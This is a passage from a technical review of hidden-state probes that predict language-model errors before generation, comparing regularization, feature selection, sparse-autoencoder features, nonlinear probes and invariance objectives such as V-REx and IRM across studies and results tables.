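Huang and colleagues tested both methods on five tasks, including price questions, finding the right name in a sentence and MMLU exam questions. On familiar data, the methods roughly matched or slightly beat the model's output probabilities. On shifted data, both beat the existing methods, and counterfactual simulation improved the average AUROC by 13.84% over earlier baselines.

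However, these shifts were narrower than a move from trivia to medicine, because they changed irrelevant details or the values filled into a prompt while the task stayed the same. Keeping the task the same suits a method that relies on a known mechanism. On a new dataset, the model may need a different mechanism, and the variable found on the old task may then be irrelevant.

### Hidden-state and causal predictors for code

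In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) tested the causal methods on larger shifts. They gave Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b a programming problem with a candidate solution and asked whether the solution was correct. Each model had to answer with a single token, "Yes" or "No".

They used the hidden state just before that token to predict two outcomes. The first was whether the model's verdict would be right, which is close to ordinary pre-generation probing because the verdict is the model's answer. The second was whether the program was correct, which makes the probe answer-conditioned because the program is already in the prompt.

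The causal variable here is the model's internal yes-or-no judgment. Campos and colleagues located it using programs that the model had judged correctly, then trained a value probe on the located directions. The probe's score for the judgment is |p(Yes) − ½|, so a state that clearly means "yes" or "no" counts as reliable. They compared this probe with other methods, including an ordinary probe on the full hidden state.

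The results depended on the model and the kind of shift:

- **New programming language.** They trained on one of Python, C++ and Java and tested on another. For Qwen3-Coder's verdicts, the value probe beat the best non-causal method by an average of 0.04 AUROC, a significant difference. It led the model's own output confidence by 0.09, compared with 0.11 without a shift. On gpt-oss, no method stood out.
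- **New benchmark.** They trained on LiveCodeBench, which has algorithmic puzzles, or BigCodeBench, which has practical tasks that call software libraries, and tested on the other. No method predicted the verdicts reliably after this change.

The researchers also compared the located directions with random sets of the same size and concluded that the gain came from the located directions, not from copying hidden states between prompts. A value probe is useful in practice because it needs no extra runs of the model, while their version of counterfactual simulation needs 16 for each program.

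Predictions of whether the program was correct transferred better between the two benchmarks, but mostly because the methods detected problems that the model tends to fail. They were much worse at distinguishing good solutions from bad ones for the same problem. This weakness matters when choosing between candidate programs, but less for a pre-generation probe, which has no candidate to evaluate. Such a probe still depends on the same signs of difficulty predicting failure on the next dataset.

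The causal methods ask for much more preparation than an ordinary probe:

| Method | What the developer needs beforehand | Extra runs per question |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probe | Graded answers from the source | None |
| Huang and colleagues' counterfactual simulation | A causal model of the task, a prompt template with known inputs, and checked examples | One for each checked example used |
| Campos and colleagues' value probe | A fixed yes-or-no question, graded verdicts, and a search for the directions that control the verdict | None |

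Huang and colleagues took their causal models from earlier research, and for their more open-ended tasks only part of the mechanism was known. A monitor for general questions would have to handle many tasks that nobody has analyzed this way. The code study's approach requires less prior analysis because every prompt asks for the same yes-or-no judgment. It might therefore work better for other repeated judgments, such as whether a document supports a claim, than for open-ended trivia or medical advice.

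## Do stronger regularization, fewer features or simpler probes help?

Stronger regularization, fewer features and simpler probes usually help when training examples are scarce relative to the size of the hidden state, as they often are for pre-generation probes. When Jafar and colleagues kept only 250 of the 2,560 hidden-state coordinates, the average AUROC on left-out datasets rose from 0.627 to 0.689 in medicine and from 0.763 to 0.807 in reading comprehension. Choosing 250 coordinates at random still gave 0.678 and 0.788, so most of the gain came from using fewer coordinates rather than from selecting the right ones. With hundreds of thousands of examples, extra regularization does almost nothing, and more flexible probes can transfer better.

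### How a probe comes to rely on topic and style

A linear probe with 2,560 weights can usually fit even random labels on nearly twice that many questions. The pooled probes of Jafar and colleagues had about 2,600 training questions in medicine and 1,300 in reading comprehension, both well below that limit.

A probe can then use topic and style as shortcuts, just as it can use prompt length. If the model happens to answer questions about drug doses wrong more often in the training data, the probe can lower its training loss by putting weight on coordinates that track doses, just as it could by using a real sign of error.

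*When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) shows that a probe with many inputs can fit even random labels. Its probe had a different task, detecting malicious instructions hidden in what a computer-using AI agent sees, and took 107,520 numbers as input. When trained on shuffled labels, it ranked its training examples perfectly by those labels but scored 0.492 on test examples with the real labels.

Scarce data also distort the probe's estimate of how coordinates vary together. A small difference between right and wrong answers means more along a direction where hidden states otherwise vary little, so logistic regression and similar methods tend to put large weights there. But with few examples, some directions look much less variable than they are. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* uses a standard result about random matrices to show the size of the problem. If the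 true variance is 1 in every direction, the estimates from n examples of d coordinates range from about

(1 − √(d/n))² to (1 + √(d/n))²

| Coordinates | Training examples | Range of estimated variances |
|---|---|---|
| 2,560 | 2,600 | 0.00006 to 3.97 |
| 250 | 2,600 | 0.48 to 1.72 |
| 3,072 | 1,220,000 | 0.90 to 1.10 |

The first row uses the dimensions of the full medical probe, and the second keeps only 250 coordinates. The third uses the dimensions of the Llama 3.2 3B probe in *Generalizable Probes*, which had about 400 examples per coordinate. Real hidden states don't have equal variance in every direction, so the numbers only illustrate why a probe with one example per coordinate needs some form of constraint.

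### Penalties, early stopping and fewer coordinates

With the L2-penalized logistic regression objective given earlier, the best weights satisfy

w = C · Σ (y − p) h

where the sum runs over the training questions, y is the label, p is the predicted probability and h is the hidden state. Each question pulls on the weights in proportion to how badly the probe predicts it. If C is large, the weights can grow until the probe fits even its oddest training questions. If C is very small, the weights stay near 0 and every prediction stays near 0.5, so all questions with the same label pull about equally hard. When both labels count equally in the loss, the sum then points from one class's average hidden state to the other's. Under a very strong penalty, in other words, logistic regression becomes a difference-of-means probe.

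Early stopping has a similar effect. Training starts with all weights at 0, changes them in small steps, and stops when the score on validation questions no longer improves. The first step of ordinary gradient descent also follows the difference of means, and later steps fit finer details. Jafar and colleagues trained an early-stopped probe as a control for an invariance method. It reached 0.691 in medicine and 0.795 in reading comprehension, about as good as a probe that keeps 250 coordinates.

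Dropping coordinates sets their weights to exactly 0. A probe with 250 coordinates can fit random labels on at most about 500 questions, so with 2,600 questions it has to rely on patterns that many of them share.

The strength of a penalty is hard to choose from source data alone. In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, AUROC on test examples of the same kind as the training data stayed between 0.994 and 0.998 as C varied from 0.001 to 100. Transfer seems more sensitive to C. In exploratory medical runs by Jafar and colleagues, the full-size probe averaged 0.576 on left-out datasets with C at 1.0 and 0.619 with C at 0.01, although the two runs may have differed in other settings.

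Developers also can't simply copy C from another study. The usual software sums the loss over all examples, so with ten times as many questions, the same C makes the penalty ten times weaker relative to the loss. *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (2026), which looks for signs of misconceptions in hidden states, instead writes the loss as an average, so its C of 1.0 would give a much stronger penalty than the same value in the usual software.

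### Choosing which coordinates to keep

Jafar and colleagues ranked coordinates by the F-statistic, which measures how well a single coordinate separates wrong answers from right ones. For two classes,

F = (n₁n₀ / n) · (μ₁ − μ₀)² / s²

where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of wrong and right answers, n is their total, μ₁ and μ₀ are the coordinate's averages for the two classes, and s² is its variance within them. With 100 wrong answers averaging 0.6, 300 right answers averaging 0.2 and a variance of 1, F is 75 × 0.16, or 12. A coordinate unrelated to errors would have an F of about 1.

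They used three versions, always computed on the source datasets:

- **Pooled F** treats all source questions as one dataset.
- **Mean F** calculates F within each source dataset and averages the results.
- **Stable F** divides that average by the standard deviation of F across datasets, which favors coordinates that separate the classes about equally well everywhere.

F has a blind spot because it squares the difference between the averages. A coordinate that is higher for wrong answers in one dataset and lower in the next can still score well. Jafar and colleagues therefore also ranked coordinates by the t-statistic, which is roughly the square root of F with the sign kept. Their signed mean-t rule averages t across datasets and ignores the sign only at the end. Two invented coordinates show the difference:

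| | t in four datasets | Mean F | Stable F | Signed mean-t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate 1 | 3, 1, 2, 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 | 2 |
| Coordinate 2 | 2, −2, 2, −2 | 4 | 400,000 | 0 |

Stable F gives a much higher score to the coordinate that keeps reversing, because its F is exactly 4 every time. With no variation in F, the score is finite only because the formula adds 0.00001 to the standard deviation.

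The next table shows the results of the leave-one-dataset-out tests.

| Coordinates kept | Medicine, AUROC | Medicine, average precision | Reading, AUROC | Reading, average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,560 | 0.627 | 0.375 | 0.763 | 0.552 |
| 250 by pooled F | 0.657 | 0.440 | 0.807 | 0.642 |
| 250 by mean F | 0.671 | 0.419 | 0.799 | 0.618 |
| 250 by stable F | 0.689 | 0.423 | 0.780 | 0.575 |
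| 250 by signed mean-t | 0.688 | 0.441 | 0.798 | 0.623 |
| 250 at random | 0.678 | 0.421 | 0.788 | 0.599 |
| 250 principal components | 0.641 | 0.387 | 0.778 | 0.552 |

Every method improved the AUROC in both groups, but the two headline gains came from different rules. Stable F gave the best medical result, and pooled F gave the best reading-comprehension result. The researchers had tried three sizes in an early medical run, of which 250 coordinates was the largest, and keeping 500 or 1,000 might work just as well.

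### Random coordinates do almost as well

The random row averages ten draws. It is the matched control for a selection rule, since it has the same number of coordinates and the same kind of probe and lacks only the rule. The differences in AUROC, with 95% intervals, are:

| Comparison | Medicine | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|
| Random 250 minus all 2,560 | +0.050 (0.020 to 0.081) | +0.026 (just above 0 to 0.053) |
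| Stable F minus random | +0.012 (−0.018 to 0.040) | −0.008 (−0.035 to 0.015) |
| Pooled F minus random | −0.021 (−0.048 to 0.006) | +0.018 (−0.007 to 0.040) |
| Signed mean-t minus random | +0.010 (−0.015 to 0.036) | +0.009 (−0.016 to 0.031) |

Choosing coordinates at random achieves about 80% of the best gain in medicine and about 60% in reading comprehension. None of the three selection rules clearly beats random choice on AUROC. Signed mean-t is the safest of them because it did slightly better than random in both groups, while each of the other two did worse than random in one. For average precision, the interval excludes zero in one of the six comparisons with random coordinates, a gain of 0.043 for pooled F in reading comprehension (0.005 to 0.072). That gain could be real, or it could be due to chance, since there were 12 comparisons in all.

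A random tenth of the coordinates probably works because the hidden state spreads information about errors over many of them. Principal components did worse with the same number of weights, especially in medicine. These are the directions along which hidden states vary most, and much of that variation may come from topic and format. So the choice of features does seem to matter, even if F-statistics don't help much in making it.

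Choosing coordinates that keep the same sign in every dataset didn't help either. Of the medical coordinates picked by a signed version of stable F, 58% kept the same sign in all eight training datasets, compared with 10.7% for the ordinary version. The signed version scored 0.677, the same as random. A probe fitted to pooled data may already give little weight to coordinates whose sign changes between datasets.

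The reduced probes passed some other checks. In medicine, the full probe's lead over a classifier that sees only words could have been chance, but stable F led that classifier by 0.107 (0.042 to 0.173). In reading comprehension, pooled F beat the full probe by 0.023 to 0.057 under all four rules for grading answers. Stable F's lead over the full probe shrank in a stricter medical test. On the four datasets with closely related datasets in the collection, the lead fell from 0.051 to 0.024 when the researchers also left out the related dataset.

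Feature selection didn't help probes transfer to a new kind of task. Stable F scored 0.415 when trained on medicine and tested on reading comprehension, and 0.458 in the other direction. Both scores were worse than the full probe's, which were near chance.

The range of penalties that Jafar and colleagues tested limits what we can conclude from these results. For all 14 of their full-size pooled probes, the search selected a C of 0.01, the strongest penalty in the range, so an even stronger one might work better. A full-size probe with C at 0.001 or 0.0001 might match the 250-coordinate probes without dropping any coordinates. A difference-of-means probe on the pooled data would test the extreme of strong regularization. Both tests would take little computation because the hidden states are already stored.

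### Sparse-autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained network that represents a hidden state as a combination of features. It has many more features than the hidden state has dimensions, but only a few are active at once. Individual features often correspond to recognizable concepts, so a probe trained on them might be able to use general signs of error and ignore details specific to one dataset.

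Jafar and colleagues tested this with 16,384 features from Gemma Scope 2, a public set of autoencoders for Gemma models, using the same layer and token as their other probes. Compared with the 2,560 ordinary coordinates, pooled training on these features changed the AUROC by +0.008 in medicine (−0.043 to 0.062) and by −0.042 in reading comprehension (−0.090 to 0.010). Random coordinates were better in both groups, by 0.042 and 0.068. In an exploratory medical run, the best selected subset of autoencoder features scored 0.660, compared with 0.679 for ordinary coordinates.

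The only encouraging result is that, in medical one-source tests, probes on autoencoder features lost less than ordinary probes when tested on another dataset (0.046 versus 0.066). But the autoencoder probes also started lower, and both kinds ended with nearly the same score (0.565 for autoencoder probes and 0.558 for ordinary ones).

Cho and colleagues provide indirect evidence on why selecting a few autoencoder features may not work. They studied GPT-2 on text that already contained the answers. Only 307 of 24,576 features correlated significantly with correctness, and even the strongest explained less than 6% of the variance, so they concluded that the signal is spread over many features. However, the autoencoder covered the middle of the network, and GPT-2's correctness signal is strongest in its last layer.

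### Compressed signals

A developer can also summarize the model's internal state in a few numbers chosen in advance, instead of selecting coordinates. Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, compared 19 signals, from raw hidden states to single measures of uncertainty. They used seven datasets in three groups: short factual questions, yes-or-no questions and multiple choice. Each dataset had about 1,000 questions, 80% of them for training, and they trained the same kind of linear probe on every signal, with early stopping. The signals come from the generated answer, so the results are indirect evidence about probes that run before the model answers.

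On the datasets they were trained on, probes on raw signals did best. Averaged over five models, hidden states averaged over layers and tokens scored 0.828, and a three-number summary that the researchers call internal variance scored 0.756. Moving to other datasets changed the order. The transfer results below are for Qwen3-8B:

| Signal | Size | New dataset, same group | New group |
|---|---|---|---|
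| Hidden states, averaged over layers and tokens | 4,096 numbers | 0.797 | 0.640 |
| Hidden state at the last answer token, last layer | 4,096 numbers | 0.792 | 0.603 |
| Attention to the prompt compared with the answer | one number per attention head | 0.821 | 0.547 |
| Internal variance | 3 numbers | 0.760 | 0.746 |
| Distance from typical correct answers | one number per layer | 0.561 | 0.458 |
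| Entropy of the next-token probabilities | 1 number | 0.389 | 0.421 |

Two of the three numbers in internal variance measure how much the hidden state differs from layer to layer, and the third is the entropy in the last row. Three numbers can't hold much information about a question's topic, which may be why the probe lost so little performance when the format changed. Raw hidden states still worked slightly better on a new dataset in the same group.

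Srey and colleagues conclude that structured and compressed signals are more robust under shift. Their table supports this for internal variance, but several other small signals did very badly, so being compact doesn't by itself make a signal robust. The broad pattern was similar on Gemma 3 12B, but the ranking of individual signals changed a lot.

A probe that uses a single number learns little except whether a high value means right or wrong, and the researchers found that this direction could reverse from one source dataset to another. One such number, a measure of variation between layers, averaged only 0.529 over five models on its own datasets, yet scored 0.661 for Qwen3-8B on new groups. The researchers attribute such apparent improvements to these reversals.

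*ICR Probe* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) also used a compact signal from finished answers, with one number per layer that measures how far the change in a token's hidden state departs from what the layer's attention would suggest. Across four datasets, its probe lost less performance on average when moved to a new dataset than two earlier probes that read hidden states directly. The probe is a small neural network with just under 16,000 parameters, many more than a linear probe on the full hidden state would need, so limiting a probe's inputs may matter more than limiting its number of parameters.

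One could compute versions of these signals before generation. The differences between layers would require only the hidden states at the last prompt token from every layer, and the entropy could come from the model's first-token probabilities. Neither study tested this.

### Linear and nonlinear probes

With small training sets, more flexible probes tend to transfer worse. Srey and colleagues trained a linear probe and a small neural network to judge claims in generated biographies, using the same 128 labeled claims and the same hidden states from Qwen3-8B. The network scored slightly higher on biographies from that source (0.737 against 0.724). The linear probe scored higher on all eight other sets of generated texts, which included a second set of biographies and texts about cities and films, with an average of 0.608 against 0.572.

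Simpler probes also gave better-calibrated probabilities in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026). With 600 training examples per domain and five models, logistic regression was the best-calibrated probe both before and after the model solved a problem. Neural networks had substantially higher calibration error in every domain. These tests didn't apply probes to domains they weren't trained on, but half of them directly tested probes that predict before the model answers.

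Mrykhin and Malykh added flexibility in a different place. Their method inserts a few trainable vectors into the prompt and learns them together with a linear probe, which for ten vectors on Qwen3-8B means about 45,000 parameters instead of 4,097. On the training datasets this raised AUROC in all nine combinations of model and dataset, eight of them clearly, by up to 0.113. They then trained on two datasets and tested on a third, using Gemma 3 12B:

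| Left-out dataset | Linear probe | With trainable vectors |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.549 | 0.625 |
| MedQA | 0.512 | 0.527 |
| GSM8K | 0.568 | 0.516 |

The added vectors helped on trivia, made little difference on medical exams and hurt on math. The three datasets differ greatly in format, and both methods were weak on all of them.

The best evidence for nonlinear probes comes from *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, which compared a neural network with three hidden layers against three kinds of linear probe, all trained on TriviaQA. The probes read a "True" or "False" added after a finished answer. The table shows the best linear result in each case.

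| Model | HaluEval, network | HaluEval, best linear | PopQA, network | PopQA, best linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.745 | 0.703 | 0.653 | 0.558 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.710 | 0.633 | 0.678 | 0.661 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.678 | 0.671 | 0.573 | 0.672 |

The network scored higher in five of the six comparisons. In the sixth, a difference-of-means probe for Qwen did better, reaching 0.672 on PopQA. That probe had scored only 0.541 on TriviaQA validation questions, so no one choosing a probe on source data would have picked it.

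The labels in this experiment favor a nonlinear probe, however. The probe had to predict whether the added word fit the answer. Let c be 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and let t be 1 for "True" and 0 for "False". If the hidden state simply adds a part for c and a part for t, every linear score has the form

score = a·c + b·t + k

The word fits when c = t = 1 or c = t = 0, and the scores for these two cases add up to a + b + 2k. The scores for the two cases where it doesn't fit have the same sum, so no linear probe can rank both fitting cases above both others, though a small network easily can. A linear probe succeeds only to the extent that the language model has already compared the word with the answer. The paper raises the possibility that its networks perform this kind of comparison. A probe that reads the end of a prompt and predicts whether the answer will be right or wrong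 doesn't have this problem.

With ordinary correct-or-incorrect labels, by contrast, Lee and colleagues found that logistic regression with an L2 penalty (0.952) matched or beat 12 alternative designs on the same datasets used for training. Most of the advantage of using all dimensions over a single direction came from estimating covariance well. A classifier based on averages and covariance closed about 73% of the gap between the two once they stabilized the covariance estimate. Cho and colleagues reduced hidden states to a few dimensions and compared each one's distances to the average right and wrong answers. This did about as well as logistic regression on nine models. Both results are for answer-conditioned probes, and neither shows whether the probes transfer to new domains.

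### How few dimensions are enough?

The compression test on Gemma 2 2B in *Generalizable Probes*, described earlier, kept only the directions along which the TriviaQA hidden states varied most. These are the AUROCs of the retrained neural network:

| Directions kept | TriviaQA | HaluEval | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,304 | 0.759 | 0.745 | 0.653 |
| 256 | 0.744 | 0.736 | 0.656 |
| 128 | 0.733 | 0.741 | 0.618 |
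| 64 | 0.719 | 0.732 | 0.585 |
| 32 | 0.713 | 0.710 | 0.540 |

Even the mildest compression brought no real gain on PopQA. A developer who looked only at TriviaQA and HaluEval would have thought 32 directions were nearly enough.

Cho and colleagues found that far fewer dimensions were best, but they chose them with partial least squares, which uses the labels to find directions whose values vary most closely with correctness. The first direction is the difference of means, and each further one refines the fit. On TruthfulQA, all 11 of their models did best with 2 to 8 directions. GPT-2's score fell from 0.758 with 3 directions to 0.621 with 32, and Mistral 7B's fell from 0.902 with 5 to 0.849 with 32. The score of the largest model, Qwen2.5 14B, fell by only 0.012.

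The two results are compatible because the first few directions chosen for their link to the labels contain most of the signal, while directions chosen for their variance may miss it entirely until hundreds are included. Using labels to choose directions can also fail, because a direction may track correctness only in the source dataset.

Cho and colleagues argue in their main text that the remedy for poor transfer is to train on more datasets "rather than to regularize harder". They reason that probes trained on different datasets point in different directions, and that a penalty can't supply a direction the training data don't reveal. In support of this, probes trained on TruthfulQA scored below chance on HaluEval even when they used only five directions.

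Their appendix, however, contains a test in which reducing dimensions helped a lot. They trained probes for Qwen2 7B on TruthfulQA alone and compared the full hidden state with five directions:

| Test dataset | All 3,584 dimensions | Five directions |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| FEVER | 0.69 | 0.79 |

The average rose from about 0.55 to 0.68 without any new data. Five-direction probes for the same model then reached 0.905 when trained jointly on three datasets, so more data brought the larger gain. But the researchers used the same L2 penalty throughout and never tested a stronger one, so their claim about stronger regularization is based on the geometry.

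In the medical tests by Jafar and colleagues, keeping only 250 random coordinates helped even when probes were trained on eight datasets, so the benefits of fewer features and more training datasets added up. Fewer dimensions probably reduce the noise in a probe's estimate of the direction that the datasets share.

### Examples per coordinate

Much of the disagreement between these studies follows the amount of training data per coordinate:

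| Study | Training examples per coordinate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Srey and colleagues, biographies | 0.03 | A linear probe transferred better than a neural network |
| Cho and colleagues, TruthfulQA | Below 1 | Five directions transferred better than 3,584 |
| Jafar and colleagues, medicine | About 1 | 250 random coordinates transferred better than 2,560 |
| *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* | 280 to 600 | A neural network usually transferred better than linear probes |

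In *Generalizable Probes*, enlarging the training set of one linear probe for Llama 3.2 3B from 20,000 examples to 1.22 million increased its AUROC on PopQA from 0.580 to 0.661, partly because a different layer then scored best on validation data. With the full data, stabilizing the covariance estimate added less than 0.01 on PopQA for this model and changed almost nothing for the other two.

The number of examples can overstate how much data a probe has. *Generalizable Probes* sampled up to 32 answers to each of 20,000 trivia questions and used each answer twice, once with each added word. A pre-generation probe gets only one hidden state per prompt, so sampling more answers gives it better labels but no new inputs. With 20,000 prompts, it would have about eight examples per coordinate of the hidden state. None of these studies tested how penalties or nonlinear probes affect transfer at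 that size.

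## Do domain-adversarial and other invariance objectives help?

There is no good evidence so far that invariance objectives help pre-generation probes. Jafar and colleagues tested V-REx, which penalizes unequal losses across datasets. Its average AUROC on left-out datasets was 0.669 in medicine and 0.790 in reading comprehension, compared with 0.691 and 0.795 for the same training without the penalty. A literature search found no direct test of domain-adversarial training on a pre-generation correctness probe. In the closest experiment, weak domain-adversarial training made no difference, and making it strong did harm.

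The idea behind these methods is still reasonable. Pooled training minimizes the average loss over all source questions, so the probe can learn a cue that predicts errors in seven datasets but misleads in an eighth. An invariance objective pushes the probe to use only cues that predict errors in the same way in every source dataset, and those cues seem more likely to work in a new one.

### Four objectives

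Domain-adversarial training is the most elaborate of the four. It trains a feature network that turns each input into a vector, a predictor that uses the vector to predict the label, and a discriminator that uses it to guess which domain the input came from. The objective, as given in *Unsupervised domain adaptation for radioisotope identification in gamma spectroscopy* (2026), amounts to

L_source − κ · L_domain

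where L_source is the predictor's loss on labeled source data, L_domain is the discriminator's loss and κ sets the strength. The feature network and predictor minimize this expression while the discriminator maximizes it. The discriminator therefore tries to identify the domain, and the feature network tries to make that impossible.

A gradient reversal layer multiplies the discriminator's gradient by −κ before it enters the feature network. Suppose the gradient of the discriminator's loss with respect to one feature is −0.2, so raising that feature slightly would lower the loss. Ordinary training would raise the feature, but with κ at 0.5, the feature network receives a gradient of +0.1 and lowers it.

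Invariant risk minimization (IRM) looks for features from which the same classifier is best in every domain. Its penalty, as *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) explains, applies to features whose best linear classifier differs between domains. For a linear probe with score s = w · h + b and predicted error probability p = σ(s), the usual practical version adds this to the loss L_e of each dataset e:

λ · g_e², where g_e = average of (p − y) · s over dataset e

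Here y is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The quantity g_e is the rate at which the loss on dataset e would change if we multiplied every score by a number slightly above 1. It is 0 when the scores already have the best scale for that dataset.

For example, suppose half the questions in each dataset score 1 and half score −1, so the probe predicts error rates of 73% and 27%. In dataset A, the true rates are 90% and 10%, and g is −0.17. In dataset B, they are 60% and 40%, and g is +0.13. The scores should be further from zero for A and closer to zero for B, so no single scale suits both. IRM pushes the probe toward other features, for which a given score corresponds to the same error rate in both datasets.

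Worst-group training, also called group DRO, minimizes only the largest of the dataset losses:

max over e of L_e

The usual implementation gives each dataset a weight, multiplies it by exp(η · L_e) after each step, where L_e is the dataset's loss and η is a step size, and rescales the weights so they add up to 1. With three datasets, equal starting weights, losses of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, and η = 1, the weights become 0.27, 0.29 and 0.44.

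V-REx keeps the average loss and adds a penalty on the variance between datasets:

average of L_e + β · variance of L_e

The same three losses average 0.6. Their squared deviations are 0.04, 0.01 and 0.09, so the variance is about 0.047. With β at 10, the objective is about 1.07. The next table compares that probe with two others.

| Probe | Losses on three datasets | Average | Worst | V-REx, β = 10 |
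|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven | 0.40, 0.50, 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.07 |
| Even | 0.58, 0.62, 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Always predicts 50% | 0.69, 0.69, 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Ordinary training ranks the uneven probe above the even one, while worst-group training and V-REx rank the even one higher. But worst-group training and V-REx also rank the useless probe in the last row above the uneven one. A probe can have equal losses across datasets because it has found a signal they all share, or because it does equally badly on all of them.

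IRM, worst-group training and V-REx need graded answers from at least two source datasets and a record of which dataset each question came from, but no target data. Domain-adversarial training can work with one labeled source plus unlabeled prompts from the target, because the discriminator's only training labels are which dataset each prompt came from. It can also use several source datasets and no target data.

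### Why a linear probe gives an adversary little to change

Domain-adversarial training was designed for networks that learn their own features, but a pre-generation probe starts from a hidden state that its training can't change. If the discriminator takes that hidden state directly as input, the reversed gradient reaches no trainable weights, and the probe is the same as it would be without a discriminator.

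A developer could instead let the discriminator read the probe's score, or put a trainable layer between the hidden state and the probe. A linear layer can only mix, rescale or drop directions of the hidden state, which the probe's own weights could already do, so the discriminator only adds another penalty to a linear probe. A deeper, nonlinear network would give the discriminator more to change, but it would also add many parameters, and most pre-generation probes have only a few hundred or a few thousand training questions to fit them.

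The other three objectives can act on the probe's weights directly, which makes them easier to try on stored hidden states.

### V-REx with and without its penalty

Jafar and colleagues ran V-REx in their leave-one-dataset-out tests. Their first attempt used plain gradient descent and had an AUROC of 0.500, no better than chance. They then switched to Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight, and added early stopping and a cap on gradient size. In medicine, they chose β from 0, 0.1, 1, 10 and 50 and also tuned the L2 penalty. In reading comprehension, they chose β from 0, 1 and 10 and kept the L2 penalty fixed.

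The matched control is the early-stopped probe from the previous section, which had the same optimizer and gradient cap but fixed β at 0.

| Method | Medicine, AUROC | Medicine, average precision | Reading, AUROC | Reading, average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logistic regression | 0.627 | 0.375 | 0.763 | 0.552 |
| V-REx, tuned β | 0.669 | 0.429 | 0.790 | 0.623 |
| Same training, β = 0 | 0.691 | 0.430 | 0.795 | 0.615 |

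V-REx beat ordinary logistic regression by 0.042 in medicine and 0.027 in reading comprehension, and average precision rose too. But the control in the last row, which had no variance penalty, gained more: 0.063 and 0.033. The improvement therefore came from the rest of the training procedure. Comparing V-REx only with ordinary logistic regression can't separate the effect of that procedure from the effect of the penalty.

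Jafar and colleagues credit early stopping and the gradient cap. Their loss may also have helped, because it gave every dataset equal weight and balanced right and wrong answers within each one. That removes much of the incentive to learn the dataset-recognition shortcut described earlier. Nobody has tested these factors separately.

The results don't prove that the penalty did harm either. The difference in medicine was −0.022, with a 95% interval from −0.048 to 0.004, and the difference in reading comprehension was only −0.005. Average precision there was slightly higher with the penalty. On three medical datasets, the tuning chose a β of 0, so the two methods were identical. These are the other six:

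| Left-out dataset | Chosen β | V-REx | β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQuAD | 10 | 0.741 | 0.755 |
| MedicationQA | 1 | 0.784 | 0.799 |
| AfriMed-QA | 10 | 0.788 | 0.795 |
| OpenMedQA | 10 | 0.722 | 0.705 |
| HealthCareMagic | 10 | 0.501 | 0.532 |
| AskD-English | 10 | 0.480 | 0.627 |

The penalty helped on OpenMedQA and hurt on the other five datasets. AskD-English alone accounts for about three quarters of the average difference, and its test set has only 10 errors.

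The tuning may be part of the problem. Jafar and colleagues chose β with validation questions from the source datasets, which can't be used to test whether a penalty helps on a dataset absent from training. It would be better to choose β by leaving out each source dataset in turn, and a developer could choose a layer the same way.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found much the same for image classifiers in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2021). According to *DISCERN* (2026), their benchmark, DomainBed, highlights how strong ordinary training is under controlled evaluation. *Against All Likelihood* (2026) describes the evidence that IRM beats ordinary training as limited. The experiment by Jafar and colleagues extends this finding to pre-generation probes, but only for one model, one layer and one of the four objectives.

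*Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) finds directions in hidden states for concepts such as refusal, and sensibly uses validation data to choose among V-REx, IRM, group DRO and no penalty. The selected versions beat other methods by the most when a cue that was correlated with the label in training disappeared or reversed. Because "no penalty" was one of the options, these gains don't measure the effect of the penalties.

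### The closest tests of adversarial training

Luo, He and colleagues (2026) came closest to a direct test in an appendix to *You Only Pass Once*, a paper on abstention. They used the hidden state before the answer, as a pre-generation probe does, to predict whether the prompt contains enough information to answer the question, rather than whether the model answers correctly.

Their system also has a small network that edits the model's hidden states to improve its answers. The edits make a difference-of-means direction worse at detecting missing information, so a second network, the map, learns to undo them before the direction scores the hidden state. Luo and colleagues trained the map against a discriminator that tried to tell examples in the training dataset, a test of everyday reasoning called αNLI, from unlabeled examples in a second dataset, HellaSwag. They used Qwen2.5-1.5B and averaged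 three runs at each strength.

| Adversarial strength | AUROC on HellaSwag |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.879 |
| 0.1 | 0.877 |
| 0.3 | 0.784 |
| 1.0 | 0.833 |
| No edits to the hidden state, so no map needed | 0.919 |

Luo and colleagues conclude that forcing the two domains to look alike erased part of the useful signal. That is plausible, but the strongest setting did less harm than the middle one, so unstable training may also have contributed. The experiment covers one small model and one pair of datasets, and the adversary had to work on the map's output instead of an ordinary hidden state.

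Adversarial training may also have had little to fix. In a separate test on Qwen2.5-7B, Luo and colleagues transferred a difference-of-means direction between four question-answering datasets, and its average accuracy fell only from 0.825 to 0.802. Networks trained to make the same judgment did much worse on new datasets.

*SIFT* (Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues, 2026) combined IRM with domain-adversarial training in a detector that predicts whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. The detector uses hidden states from the finished reasoning, so the result is only indirect evidence about pre-generation probes. It scored 0.72 on the paper's overall measure of robustness, against 0.67 for the best single alternative, but an ensemble of four runs with different random seeds reached 0.71. When the detector and the ensemble made predictions on the same share of cases,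 they scored 0.64 and 0.62, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.21).

More than 80% of the disagreement between verdicts in that study came from random seeds, not from the change in data. A penalty that makes a detector more stable across seeds can therefore appear to protect it against new domains. Averaging over several seeds takes little compute and controls for this, alongside the zero-penalty run. Invariance training may still have helped with transfer between language models. When Mohammad and colleagues trained on three or four models and tested on another, AUROC reached 0.65, and they found that IRM contributed more to this than the adversary did.

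### What goes wrong when error rates differ

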